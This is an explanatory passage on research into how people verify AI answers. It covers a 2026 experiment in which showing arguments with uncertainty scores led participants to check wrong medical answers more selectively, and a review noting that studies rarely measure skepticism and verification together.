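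*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded which AI answers people checked. Its 192 participants each saw answers to eight medical questions, four of them wrong, and could open links or search the web. Among participants who saw plain answers, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Another group, which saw each answer as separate arguments with an uncertainty score beside each, searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones.

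This second group used search to check about 25% of answers overall, compared with 34% in the first group. Their confidence in the AI's answers was not significantly different, and they seem to have chosen better which answers to check, though the number of checks alone would suggest that they trusted the AI more.

Checks that don't target wrong answers are harder to interpret. Someone who checks right and wrong answers equally often may be following a routine, or may distrust the system without knowing which answers are wrong. Asking people beforehand which answers they doubt most would help to distinguish these explanations. Someone who can say which answers they doubt but checks every answer equally often is probably following a routine.

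Researchers rarely record both whether people doubt an answer and whether they check it. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification and reliance, and note that people can doubt an answer and still use it, or reject it without checking. All 18 studies they compare examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined skepticism. None examined both skepticism and verification, so none could show how many people doubted an answer and left it unchecked.
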